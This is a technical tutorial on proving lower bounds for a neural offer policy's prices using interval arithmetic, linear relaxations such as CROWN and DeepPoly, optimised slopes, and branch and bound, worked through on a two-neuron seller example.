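# Output-range analysis for proving that a neural policy's offers stay above a reservation value

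## Reservation values, offer policies and the floor to be proved

Output-range analysis takes a neural network and a set of possible inputs, and computes an interval proven to contain every output the network can produce on that set. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) was written with controllers and image classifiers in mind. An out-of-range command from a controller can lock a robot arm or push a car's throttle past its rated limit. A program that negotiates a price takes in numbers that describe the situation and returns one number, much as a controller does. A seller needs the lower end of the interval. If the analysis proves a lower end of 88, no sequence of bids can bring the asking price below 88.

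Such a bound has to protect the seller's reservation value r, the lowest price at which a deal is at least as good for the seller as no deal. If a workshop is selling a used lathe and a dealer has promised to take it for 88 if nobody else does, then r is 88. Selling at 95 leaves the workshop 7 better off than no deal, and selling at 80 leaves it 8 worse off, even if it paid only 60 for the lathe. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores sellers in this way, with price minus r for a deal and zero for none. A buyer has a maximum price instead, and a price that suits both exists only if that maximum is at least r.

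A negotiator's reservation value r is usually private, and it affects both what they ask for and what they must refuse. Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, give the example of Bo, who has time to make a friend only one dinner proposal. Sushi is worth 0.9 to Bo and has a 20% chance of acceptance, while fast food is worth 0.3 and has a 90% chance. Bo should propose fast food if there is no fallback (an expected value of 0.27 against 0.18), but sushi if there is a frozen meal at home worth 0.2 (0.34 against 0.29). A good fallback makes it sensible to ask for more, so a seller's offers are often well above r. The seller can then claim that its offers never fall below a floor c, where c ≥ r.

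### A price from a network

An offer policy is a deterministic neural network that maps the state of a negotiation to a price. The state might consist of the buyer's latest bid, the seller's own last offer and the number of rounds left, each rescaled to a convenient range. In a feed-forward network these numbers pass through a series of layers. Every neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through an activation function. The usual choice is the ReLU, which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. With W for the weights and b for the biases, a network with two hidden layers computes

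z₁ = ReLU(W₀x + b₀), z₂ = ReLU(W₁z₁ + b₁), y = W₂z₂ + b₂,

where x is the list of inputs and y is the price. Training sets the weights and biases. After that they stay fixed, and the same state always produces the same offer. Because a ReLU is two straight lines joined at a corner, the whole function is continuous and consists of flat pieces that meet where some neuron switches on or off.

Bargaining networks of this kind can be small. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward) to train a policy with two layers of 64 neurons to negotiate freight rates. The policy outputs a single number between 0 and 1, which places the offer between the worst price the agent may accept and its target. For a carrier, which sells transport, on a route with a reference price of $1,000, offers must fall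 between $925 and $1,075, and an output of 0.4 means an offer of $985. An agent that makes an offer outside the allowed range forfeits the negotiation.

Other designs fit the definition less well. The networks in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) have ReLU layers 256 neurons wide, but they choose from a list of legal candidate offers instead of computing a price. The network in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) takes the opponent's offer and the time step and computes the centre and spread of a probability distribution, from which the offer is drawn. Two of the distributions Chang tried, the normal and the Cauchy, have no lowest value, so proving a floor for the centre does not prove one for the offers. For a provable floor, a designer would have to offer the centre itself or cut off the draw at some minimum.

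### A seller with two neurons

A network small enough to check by hand can carry most of the argument:

y(x) = 100 + 40 ReLU(x) − 20 ReLU(x + 0.5)

The input x is the buyer's latest bid, rescaled so that −1 is the lowest bid the trading platform allows and 1 the highest. The network has one hidden layer with two neurons. Its output is 40 times the first neuron's value, minus 20 times the second's, plus 100.

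| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x + 0.5) | Offer y(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 90 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 110 |

This seller asks 100 for bids up to −0.5. As the bid rises from −0.5 to 0, the asking price drops to 90, a concession to a buyer who has started to move, and above 0 it climbs to 110. The price changes slope only at −0.5 and 0, where the neurons switch, so its highest and lowest values must be among the four in the table. The true range over all allowed bids is therefore [90, 110], and the true minimum, written m, is 90, which occurs only at x = 0.

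We can't read off a larger network this way. Two layers of 64 neurons have up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of neurons switched on and off. Many of these never occur, but the rest may still be too many to list in a table.

### What counts as a proof

Write X for the input region, the set of inputs over which the seller makes its claim, and t for the threshold, which is either r or c. The claim is

for every x in X, y(x) ≥ t.

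The claim is false if any input in X gives a price below t. It is equivalent to m ≥ t, but m is unknown for a network of any size. An analysis provides a certified lower bound L, a number proved to be no higher than m. Dutta and colleagues require more: bounds on both ends of the range, each within a chosen tolerance of the true value. Proving a price floor only requires L ≥ t, because m ≥ L.

In the workshop's case, the threshold t is 88 and the policy's lowest offer m is 90, so the margin, m − t, is 2. A method that returned a lower bound L of 89 would prove the claim, but one that returned 80 would prove only that the offers stay above 80, leaving open whether the policy breaks the threshold or the bound is loose. The proof succeeds exactly when the gap between the lowest offer and the bound, m − L, is no larger than the margin. If the proof fails for a policy that respects the threshold,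 the failure is a false alarm.

Trials bound m from above. The offer of 90 at x = 0 shows that m is at most 90, and a trial that returned 87 would have refuted the claim. A verifier, a program that tries to settle such claims, can return three answers, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) encodes as 1 for proved, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for inconclusive. A verifier is sound if it never proves a false claim, and complete if it never returns "inconclusive". *FAME* (2026) describes exact solvers as complete, and methods that enclose the true outputs in a larger set as sound but able to end in "don't know". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always returns "inconclusive" is sound. It is harder to make L high enough to be useful, whether L comes from an interval per neuron or from straight-line limits on each ReLU.

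A program can also be unsound even when the method it implements is sound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the benchmark SoundnessBench, in which every claim is false. Its designers planted some counterexamples where standard search methods have trouble finding them. A verifier that reports a proof on any of these problems very probably has a bug. The benchmark exists because nobody knows the right answer to ordinary hard problems, so a wrong "proved" can go unnoticed.

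### How wide the region has to be

A proof covers only the inputs in X. Most verification research takes X to be a small neighbourhood of one data point. The typical claim is local robustness, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines as the property that no change smaller than some ε to the pixels of a correctly classified image alters its label. Dutta and colleagues proved that no change to a block of 5 by 10 pixels in the corner of one handwritten 5 would alter its label. They also used a wider X for a controller with three inputs and 500 neurons, letting every input range over [−0.5, 0.5], and found that its command always stays between about −2.69 and 3.00.

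Proving a price floor requires a region like the controller's, because the buyer chooses the bids. If X contains only bids within 0.05 of −0.5, the example network's lowest offer in X is 99, and a seller could truthfully present a proof that its offers there never fall below 99. The buyer could then bid 0, which is outside X, and receive an offer of 90. The natural choice for X is a box with one interval per input, wide enough to include every state the negotiation can reach.

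Such a claim is global in the everyday sense, but in this literature "global robustness" means that similar inputs anywhere in the space lead to similar outputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls such claims about pairs of inputs relational. They take far more computation to verify. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), earlier tools for one form of global robustness handle only tens of neurons, while tools for local robustness handle thousands. A floor concerns one input at a time, so verifying it avoids the extra computation of comparing pairs, though a wide region makes bounds looser.

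The inputs a proof must cover can depend on code outside the network. One of the freight agents that de Avila-Armenta and colleagues trained has an input that summarises how its other negotiations are going. This input always held a neutral default value during training. The deployed agent negotiates several deals at once, which would change this value, so its code resets the input to the default before every decision. A proof about this agent could therefore treat the input as a single point. If someone deleted the resetting code, that proof would no longer apply, and a new one would have to cover the full interval from 0 to 1.

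### Why a 0.0% failure rate is not a floor

Researchers usually show that a negotiating agent respects its reservation value by counting failures. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to sell one product to several buyers at once. The model received a reward of −1 for proposing or accepting a price below the seller's private cost and 0 for walking away, so the cost serves as the reservation value r. The model sold or offered below cost in 14.8% of test episodes before training and 0.0% afterwards.

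That figure covers 256 episodes, two for each of 128 products that the model had not seen in training, with some randomness in the model's replies. One fixed buyer model played all the buyers, and its opening bids were always between 25% and 30% of the list price. A further test used five buyers instead of three, a wider spread of budgets, no restriction on opening bids and three versions of the buyer model, and the rate was again 0.0%. These results are good evidence about ordinary behaviour, and they also cover acceptances, which a bound on offers does not.

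Zero failures in 256 episodes is weaker evidence about rare behaviour. If the episodes were independent draws, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.0% with the result, but the usual formula gives zero whenever there are no failures, however small the sample. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,800 episodes for each of 13 language models. Seven of the models had no critical violations, a category that includes breaches of the reservation value, and two had a rate of 0.06%, or one episode in 1,800. An agent with that failure rate would show no failures in a 256-episode test about 87% of the time.

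The rate depends on the test as much as on the agent. One untrained model in the panel of Liu and colleagues sold or offered below cost in 3.9% of episodes in the original test and 0.0% in the changed one, while another rose from 38.3% to 45.3%. On the buyer's side, *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a trained buyer's adherence to its budget as "almost flawless". Measurement can hardly support a stronger claim, because a counterpart looking for an exception will not draw its bids from the test distribution.

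More trials lower the plausible failure rate but cannot prove the claim for every input. Three extra neurons could make the example network's asking price fall from 96 to 76 and recover within an interval 0.00002 wide near x = 0.3. Ten thousand random bids would miss that interval about 90% of the time, but a buyer who knew the weights could hit it with the first bid. Such a sharp dip needs weights in the millions, which training would seldom produce. With more inputs, though, even a gentle dip can be hard to find. If a policy has ten inputs, and the price falls too low only when each of them lies in a particular fifth of its range, the bad region takes up about one ten-millionth of the input space. Trials can prove the claim only when combined with some fact about the inputs between them, such as a limit on how fast the price can change, and that fact has to come from the weights.

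## Lower bounds from intervals and linear relaxations

The simplest way to get a bound from the weights is interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the network with an interval. The bid x, which ranges from −1 to 1, becomes [−1, 1]. Each layer turns the previous layer's intervals into new ones, and the last layer gives an interval that must contain the price. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the arithmetic in a compact form and uses the method, which predates the paper, to train image classifiers.

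### One interval per neuron

The affine part of a layer is the weighted sum Wx + b, before the activation function. Write each incoming interval as a centre c and a radius r, which is half its width. The outgoing intervals then have

centre Wc + b, radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. Moving one input by up to r changes a weighted sum by up to |w|r in either direction, and in the worst case every input moves in the harmful direction at once. The rule for a ReLU is simpler still. Its output never falls as its input rises, so over an input interval [l, u] the output runs from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u).

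In the example network, the first neuron's input is x, which lies in [−1, 1], and the second's is x + 0.5, which lies in [−0.5, 1.5]. The two ReLU outputs therefore lie in [0, 1] and [0, 1.5]. Those intervals have centres 0.5 and 0.75, and radii of the same size. With output weights 40 and −20 and a bias of 100,

centre = 100 + 40 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.75 = 105,
radius = 40 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.75 = 35.

The offer is certain to lie in [70, 140], but this interval is loose because the true range is [90, 110]. Dividing the true width of 20 by the computed width of 70 gives a tightness of about 0.29, where 1 would be exact. A lower bound of 70 is too low to prove that the offer stays above the workshop's reservation value of 88.

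The 20-unit gap between 70 and 90 arises because interval arithmetic ignores that both ReLU outputs depend on the same bid x. An offer of 70 would require the first ReLU to output 0, which happens only for bids of 0 or less, and the second to output 1.5, which happens only for a bid of 1. No bid does both. Each interval is exact by itself, and the error enters when the output layer combines them. Similarly, 20 ReLU(x) − 20 ReLU(x) is always zero, but interval arithmetic puts it in [−20, 20].

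A bargaining policy is likely to have much of this cancellation. If some neurons raise the price as the bid rises and others lower it, the offer is the difference between large terms, and interval arithmetic adds up their worst cases. Gowal and colleagues accept that the bounds can be weak for an arbitrary network. They train the network to make the bounds tight, which doesn't help someone who has to analyse a policy without retraining it.

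### Two lines around a ReLU

A better method keeps each neuron as a function of x for as long as possible, so that opposing terms can cancel before it takes a worst case. Affine layers are easy to handle because a weighted sum of linear functions is linear. A ReLU whose input is never negative passes the input on, and one whose input is never positive outputs zero, so both are linear too. The remaining neurons are unstable, meaning that their input range [l, u] satisfies l < 0 < u.

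Linear relaxation encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. Over [l, u] the graph of the ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then climbs to (u, u). Since it only ever bends upwards, the straight line joining its two end points lies on or above it:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This upper line has slope u/(u − l). Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, because it is at most z for positive z and at most 0 for negative z. The lines for α = 0 and α = 1, together with the upper line, form a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) introduced this kind of approximation to help an exact solver, which added the linear constraints to its description of the network.

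The upper line exceeds the ReLU most at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). This gap depends on both the width of the range and how evenly it straddles zero. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, compare a neuron with input range [−2, 18] to one with range [−4, 4]. Their upper lines are 0.9z + 1.8 and 0.5z + 2, so the second neuron has the larger maximum error (2 versus 1.8), although its range is less than half as wide.

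For the example's first neuron, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5. For the second, l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, so the upper line is 0.75(z + 0.5). Since its input z is x + 0.5, the line is 0.75x + 0.75 in terms of the bid x.

### Substituting back to the input

Call the two ReLU outputs h₁ and h₂, so that y = 100 + 40h₁ − 20h₂. A lower bound on y needs something no larger than y in its place. The weight on h₁ is positive, so h₁ must give way to its lower line. The weight on h₂ is negative, and a larger h₂ means a lower price, so h₂ must give way to its upper line:

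y ≥ 100 + 40αx − 20(0.75x + 0.75) = 85 + (40α − 15)x.

Now x appears once, and the rising and falling terms have partly cancelled. A linear function over an interval is smallest at one of the two ends. With several inputs the rule works input by input: take the lower end of the interval if the coefficient is positive and the upper end if it is negative. In the example this gives a certified lower bound of

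L = 85 − |40α − 15|.

A buyer with a ceiling would need an upper bound on the offer. To get one, we swap the roles of the lines, using the upper line for h₁ and a lower line for h₂. If the lower line has slope 1, the terms in x cancel and the bound is y ≤ 110, which is exact.

In a deeper network, the analysis repeats this step from the output back to the input. At each layer, the current bound is a linear function of that layer's ReLU outputs. The analysis replaces each output that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each output that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. Substituting the affine layer's formula then gives a linear function of the previous layer's ReLU outputs. At the input, the result is a single linear function of the negotiation state that lies below the price everywhere in the input region.

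Two groups published nearly the same algorithm within a few months of each other. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. DeepPoly comes from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that runs a program on sets of values instead of single ones.

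Singh and colleagues use a small network to show how the substitution tightens a bound. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range over [−1, 1], and a quantity in the second layer equals ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Each ReLU is at most 2, so adding the separate bounds gives an upper bound of 4. Replacing each ReLU with its upper line gives 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. The x₂ terms cancel, leaving x₁ + 2 and an upper bound of 3, which is closer to the true maximum of 2.

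The same network also shows why the calculation should include the claim being proved. The network has two outputs, and the aim is to prove that the first always exceeds the second. Their separate ranges are [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which only show that the difference is at least −1. Treating the difference as one extra output and substituting it back as a whole gives a range of [1, 4], which proves the claim. A seller whose policy returns a list price and a discount as two outputs should likewise bound the net price directly.

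### Choosing the slope

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but some are much better than others.

| Slope α | Lower bound as a function of the bid | Worst bid | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 − 15x | 1 | 70 |
| 0.375 | 85 | any | 85 |
| 0.5 | 85 + 5x | −1 | 80 |
| 1 | 85 + 25x | −1 | 60 |

With α = 0, the linear relaxation gives the same lower bound as plain intervals, 70, and with α = 1 it gives a worse bound of 60. A program can always compute both bounds and keep the higher one, since both are valid. The best slope is α = 0.375, where 40α equals 15 and the bound no longer depends on the bid.

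The original tools fixed the slope by a rule of thumb. For each neuron, CROWN and DeepPoly choose whichever slope, 0 or 1, minimises the area between the upper and lower lines. That slope is 1 when u is larger than |l| and 0 when it is smaller. The first neuron in the example has range [−1, 1], so the two slopes tie. CROWN breaks ties in favour of 1 and certifies 60 on this network, while DeepPoly breaks them in favour of 0 and certifies 70. An older method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, here 0.5, and certifies 80.

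On large image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN's rule certified robustness to changes 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could, so this example does not show that Fast-Lin is the better method. It does show a limitation of any rule based on area, which depends only on the one neuron's input range. The best slope depends on what the rest of the network does with that neuron's output, and in this case on the −15x that comes from its neighbour.

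Keeping both lower lines would avoid the choice. The price for every bid would then be at least the larger of 85 − 15x and 85 + 25x, a bound whose smallest value is 85. DeepPoly does not do this because, as Singh and colleagues explain, each neuron with a positive coefficient doubles the number of combined lower bounds, so p such neurons give 2ᵖ bounds, or more than a billion when p is 30.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, proposed searching for good slopes instead, a method now known as α-CROWN. The program starts with slopes chosen by a rule of thumb, then computes the bound and how fast it changes with each slope. It moves every slope a little in the direction that raises the bound, resets any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1, and repeats. This is the same gradient method that trains neural networks, except that it adjusts the slopes and holds the weights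 fixed.

In the example, the bound initially rises by 40 per unit of α from α = 0. A step to α = 0.2 raises it from 70 to 78, and a second step to 0.4 raises it to 84. Another step of that size would return α to 0.2, so the program has to shorten its steps to approach 0.375. Every slope in the range is valid, so the program can stop at any point and still have a proven lower bound, though stopping early makes it less tight.

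*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) applies α-CROWN to networks that encode data for transmission, and describes the older DeepPoly as the same algorithm with zero optimisation steps. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation and optimised slopes with splitting into cases.

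### Bounds on hidden layers

To construct the triangle around a ReLU, the program needs the range [l, u] of the ReLU's input. In the first hidden layer, these inputs are linear functions of the negotiation state, so if the input region is a box, the interval rule gives their exact ranges. The rule is generally not exact in later layers, where the program has to compute bounds on each ReLU's input before it can construct the triangle.

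Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, give the two usual ways to find the hidden ranges. The program can compute them with interval arithmetic, or it can treat each hidden neuron as the network's output and run the backward substitution for it, once for l and once for u. With the second method, the program uses the bounds already proved for earlier layers to find the input range of each ReLU, replaces the ReLUs with lines that fit those ranges, and substitutes back to obtain the new bound, repeating these steps for each new layer (*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, 2026).

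The tightness of these hidden ranges matters because a loose range can make a stable neuron count as unstable. Suppose the example's formula, with 80 subtracted, gave the input to a neuron in a second hidden layer rather than the price. The input's true range would be [10, 30], so the ReLU would always be on. Interval arithmetic gives [−10, 60], so the neuron counts as unstable and its upper line is too high by as much as 8.6. Linear relaxation with the best slope gives [5, 30], which proves that the neuron is always on. The neuron then needs no triangle and adds no error to later calculations.

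A slope in the first layer can thus affect the final bound because it appears in the linear function that backward substitution produces and helps set the ranges that determine the triangles of later layers. Xu and colleagues include both effects in the gradient.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing verifiers usually compute the hidden ranges once at the start, for instance with α-CROWN, and leave them fixed while they work on the final bound. Hidden neurons usually outnumber the outputs by several orders of magnitude, so recomputing all the ranges for every sub-problem takes too long. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a full recomputation can take 10 seconds per sub-problem. *Clip-and-Verify* instead uses linear constraints that the verifier has already derived to shrink the input box, then re-evaluates the stored linear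 bounds over the smaller box, which takes 0.3 seconds.

### The linear program over all triangles

All of these methods approximate the same optimisation problem. Each neuron has its own variable, the affine layers are exact equations, each unstable ReLU's input and output must lie in its triangle, and the objective is to minimise the price. The constraints and the price are linear, so this is a linear program, and reliable solvers for linear programs have existed for decades. Every real run of the network satisfies the constraints, so the program's minimum can't be higher than the true minimum m.

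In the example, the lowest price for a given x has h₁ at the bottom of its triangle, max(0, x), and h₂ at the top of its own, 0.75x + 0.75. The program therefore minimises

85 + 40 max(0, x) − 15x,

which is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 85. The result matches the bound from the best slope, and this is no accident. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that CROWN, DeepPoly and several other methods are all ways of solving such a program approximately. CROWN and DeepPoly do so greedily, by committing to one lower and one upper line for each neuron before they know the answer.

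The slopes correspond to quantities in the linear program's dual, a related problem whose feasible points each give a lower bound on the original minimum. With α = 0.375, the lower line for h₁ combines the triangle's two lower sides, with weight 0.375 on h₁ ≥ x and 0.625 on h₁ ≥ 0. Solving the dual finds the best combination. Xu and colleagues explain that the best slopes for given hidden ranges produce a bound equal to the optimum of the linear program with the same ranges.

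They also point out that α-CROWN can do better than the linear program in a network with more than one hidden layer. The linear program needs fixed hidden ranges, because it would no longer be linear if they were variables. Suppose DeepPoly's slopes give the second-layer neuron from before a range of [−10, 30]. The linear program would keep the triangle for that range throughout, and at an input of 10 it would allow an output as high as 15. α-CROWN's search over slopes can raise the lower end of the range above zero as it runs, which removes the triangle.

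Xu and colleagues plot a trial in which the linear program initially gives a much better bound than bound propagation with rule-of-thumb slopes. Bound propagation with optimised slopes soon gives a better bound than that linear program. A second linear program, built on the improved hidden ranges, gives a slightly better bound still. The gradient search is not guaranteed to find the best slopes, so neither method gives the better bound in every case.

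At the linear program's solution, x = 0, the network's offer is 90. The program's bound is 85 because the relaxation allows h₂ = 0.75 where the real ReLU outputs 0.5, and 20 times the difference of 0.25 is 5. This gap is larger than the workshop's margin of 2, so the bound does not prove that the offers stay above 88. Better slopes cannot help, because the limit comes from treating each ReLU's triangle separately.

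### Other activation functions

Interval arithmetic handles any activation function that never decreases, such as the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh, in the same way as the ReLU. GELU and Swish, smooth relatives of the ReLU that are common in language models, need more care. As the input falls below zero, their output dips below zero and then rises back towards it, so evaluating them only at the ends of an interval can miss the lowest value.

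Linear relaxation needs one line above the activation curve and one below. For tanh and the sigmoid, CROWN uses chords and tangents. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, give a method that covers almost any function f. It fixes a slope s, then shifts the line sz by the largest value of f(z) − sz over [l, u] to get the upper line and by the smallest value to get the lower line. For a ReLU with s = u/(u − l), the upper line is the upper side of the triangle.

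The offset makes the line a valid bound for any slope, so a gradient search can vary the slope freely. With this method, the relaxations for a shared set of functions take 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN. In the paper's tests, the method proved up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier tools.

### What each method costs

| Method | Lower bound on the example | Work required |
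|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 70 | About two ordinary evaluations of the network |
| Linear relaxation, rule-of-thumb slopes | 60 (CROWN) or 70 (DeepPoly) | A backward substitution for every hidden layer and for the output |
| Linear relaxation, optimised slopes | 85 | The same kind of backward pass, repeated for each optimisation step |
| Linear program over all triangles | 85 | A separate program for each bound, including those on hidden neurons |

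For a network with m layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues estimate that CROWN takes about m²n³ operations. The m is squared because each layer needs its own substitution all the way back to the input. This is more computation than intervals require, but still modest. In 2018 CROWN could bound a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. For the freight policy, with two layers of 64 neurons, the formula gives on the order of a million operations, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

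Linear programs scale worse. The freight policy would need 128 of them to find a lower and an upper bound for each neuron in the second hidden layer, and one more for the floor, which is still feasible. Routine use is impractical for large image classifiers, where tightening the hidden ranges this way can take millions of programs, one or more for each neuron. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years on their experiments with exact solutions.

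The difference is larger on a GPU, the type of chip used to train neural networks, because a GPU can quickly do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Backward substitution consists mostly of matrix multiplications, plus a choice of line for each neuron that depends only on that neuron's range and the sign of its coefficient, so all the neurons in a layer can be bounded together. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) compares the procedure to the backward pass that computes gradients in training, with about the same running time. Standard training software can therefore run it with little modification.

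A linear-program solver takes many steps that depend on one another, and it usually runs on a CPU. Li and colleagues note that a verifier that combines such a solver with GPU computation has to keep waiting for the slower part. Xu and colleagues estimate that optimising slopes on a GPU is ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program. Zhou and colleagues measured a larger difference for a related task, tightening bounds with extra linear constraints. Their GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds per round, while a leading commercial solver took 2.47 seconds even when stopped after ten iterations. The two sets of bounds had similar errors.

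Memory can limit the verification of very large networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* addresses this by spreading the weights over several GPUs, a technique borrowed from training large models. A price policy with a few thousand weights is far smaller than these networks.

Speed is also why verifiers use these bounds instead of slower, tighter ones. If the bound for the whole region fails, a verifier can split the region into many smaller ones and bound them all in one batch. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes linear bound propagation as the basis of the best current verifiers and extends it to controllers whose output affects their next input. A seller whose last offer is part of the next state is one such controller. A proof over a box that allows every possible last offer is still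 valid for that seller, but it also covers combinations of bid and offer that no actual negotiation would reach.

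## Finding the true minimum with branch and bound

Linear relaxation gave a lower bound of 85 for the example seller, too low to prove that its offers never fall below 88. Dividing the bids into two cases closes the gap. If the second neuron is off, h₂ is 0 and the offer is 100 + 40h₁, which is at least 100 because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. If the neuron is on, h₂ is exactly x + 0.5 and the offer is

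y = 90 + 40h₁ − 20x.

Replacing h₁ with its lower line 0.5x cancels the last term and leaves 90. Every bid falls into one of the two cases, so no offer is below 90, and one split is enough to prove the claim.

This method, branch and bound, works for any ReLU network. A verifier starts with a single problem, the whole input region, and repeats four steps:

1. Bound: compute a certified lower bound for each open sub-problem, usually by linear relaxation.
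2. Prune: discard every sub-problem whose bound reaches the threshold. If none is left, the claim is true.
3. Search: try promising inputs in the remaining sub-problems. An offer below the threshold refutes the claim and ends the run.
4. Split: divide a remaining sub-problem in two and return to step 1.

The loop also bounds the true minimum m from both sides. The lowest bound among all the sub-problems, including the discarded ones, is a certified lower bound for the whole region, and m can't be higher than the lowest offer found so far. In the example, the bound before the split is 85 and a trial bid of 0 gives an offer of 90, so m is between 85 and 90. After the split, the sub-problems have lower bounds of 90 and 100, so m is exactly 90. A verifier that only has to settle one threshold can often stop long before the lower bound meets the lowest offer found. In the experiments in *Lookahead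 Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the verifier α,β-CROWN first looks for a counterexample, then bounds the whole region, and splits only if neither step settles the claim.

### Why the exact question is hard

Splitting can take a very long time. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out that a network with n ReLUs can lead to 2ⁿ sub-problems in the worst case, and that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. For a floor, the question is whether any input in the region produces an offer below it. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, in this case an input that produces such an offer. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known algorithm solves every instance of one in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

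In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the original proof. For example, Katz and colleagues had not shown that the evidence for a "yes" can always be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Negating the output of their construction gives an offer policy that encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C".

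Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and the price starts at 100. Every input v lowers the price by ReLU(0.5 − v) + ReLU(v − 0.5), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when v is exactly 0 or 1. Each clause adds another ReLU that can raise the price. The clause above adds ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 when C is true and A and B are false, and 0 for the other seven combinations. With n variables, the price can therefore fall to 100 − n/2 only if some assignment satisfies every clause. If none does, and each clause has three different variables, the lowest price is at least 101 − n/2. Anyone who could quickly check a floor between those two values for every policy of this kind could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

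A verifier can disprove a floor with a single input, but may need to check an enormous number of cases to prove one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports a test that shows this difference, using 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable. The verifier PyRAT found a satisfying input for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsatisfiable. Three other tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA, settled all 100, which shows that good software can solve many instances of an NP-complete problem in minutes.

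Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. Fixing every ReLU as on or off leaves a linear program. The problem is hard because of the number of on/off combinations, which halves with each neuron that the hidden bounds prove stable.

### Splitting a neuron or splitting an input

Splitting a neuron creates two cases, one with its ReLU on and one with it off. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the verifier no longer needs the triangle relaxation for that neuron. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron along a branch, a linear program finds the exact minimum for that branch, so neuron splitting always reaches an answer given enough time.

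Splitting an input cuts one side of the box in two. A smaller box narrows the input range of many neurons at once, so some become stable without being split themselves. If we cut the example's bids at 0, the first neuron is off in the lower half and both neurons are on in the upper half. Linear relaxation then gives a bound of 90 in each half. This cut happens to fall exactly where the offer is lowest. A cut at 0.1 gives bounds of about 89.1 and 92, which still prove the claim but only show that m is between 89.1 and 90.

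Enough input splits can even rescue plain interval arithmetic, whose bound for the whole region was only 70. For bids from a to b, its lower bound is 100 + 40 ReLU(a) − 20 ReLU(b + 0.5), and four boxes are enough:

| Bids | Interval lower bound |
|---|---|
| −1 to 0.1 | 88 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 88 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 98 |

Each of the first three boxes extends as far as the threshold allows, so three boxes could not cover the region. A verifier that isn't given these cut points and always halves a box ends up with six boxes after computing 11 bounds. If the threshold were exactly 90, this verifier would never finish, because the interval bound for bids from 0 to b is 90 − 20b, which is below 90 however small the box is. Linear relaxation needs only one cut in this example.

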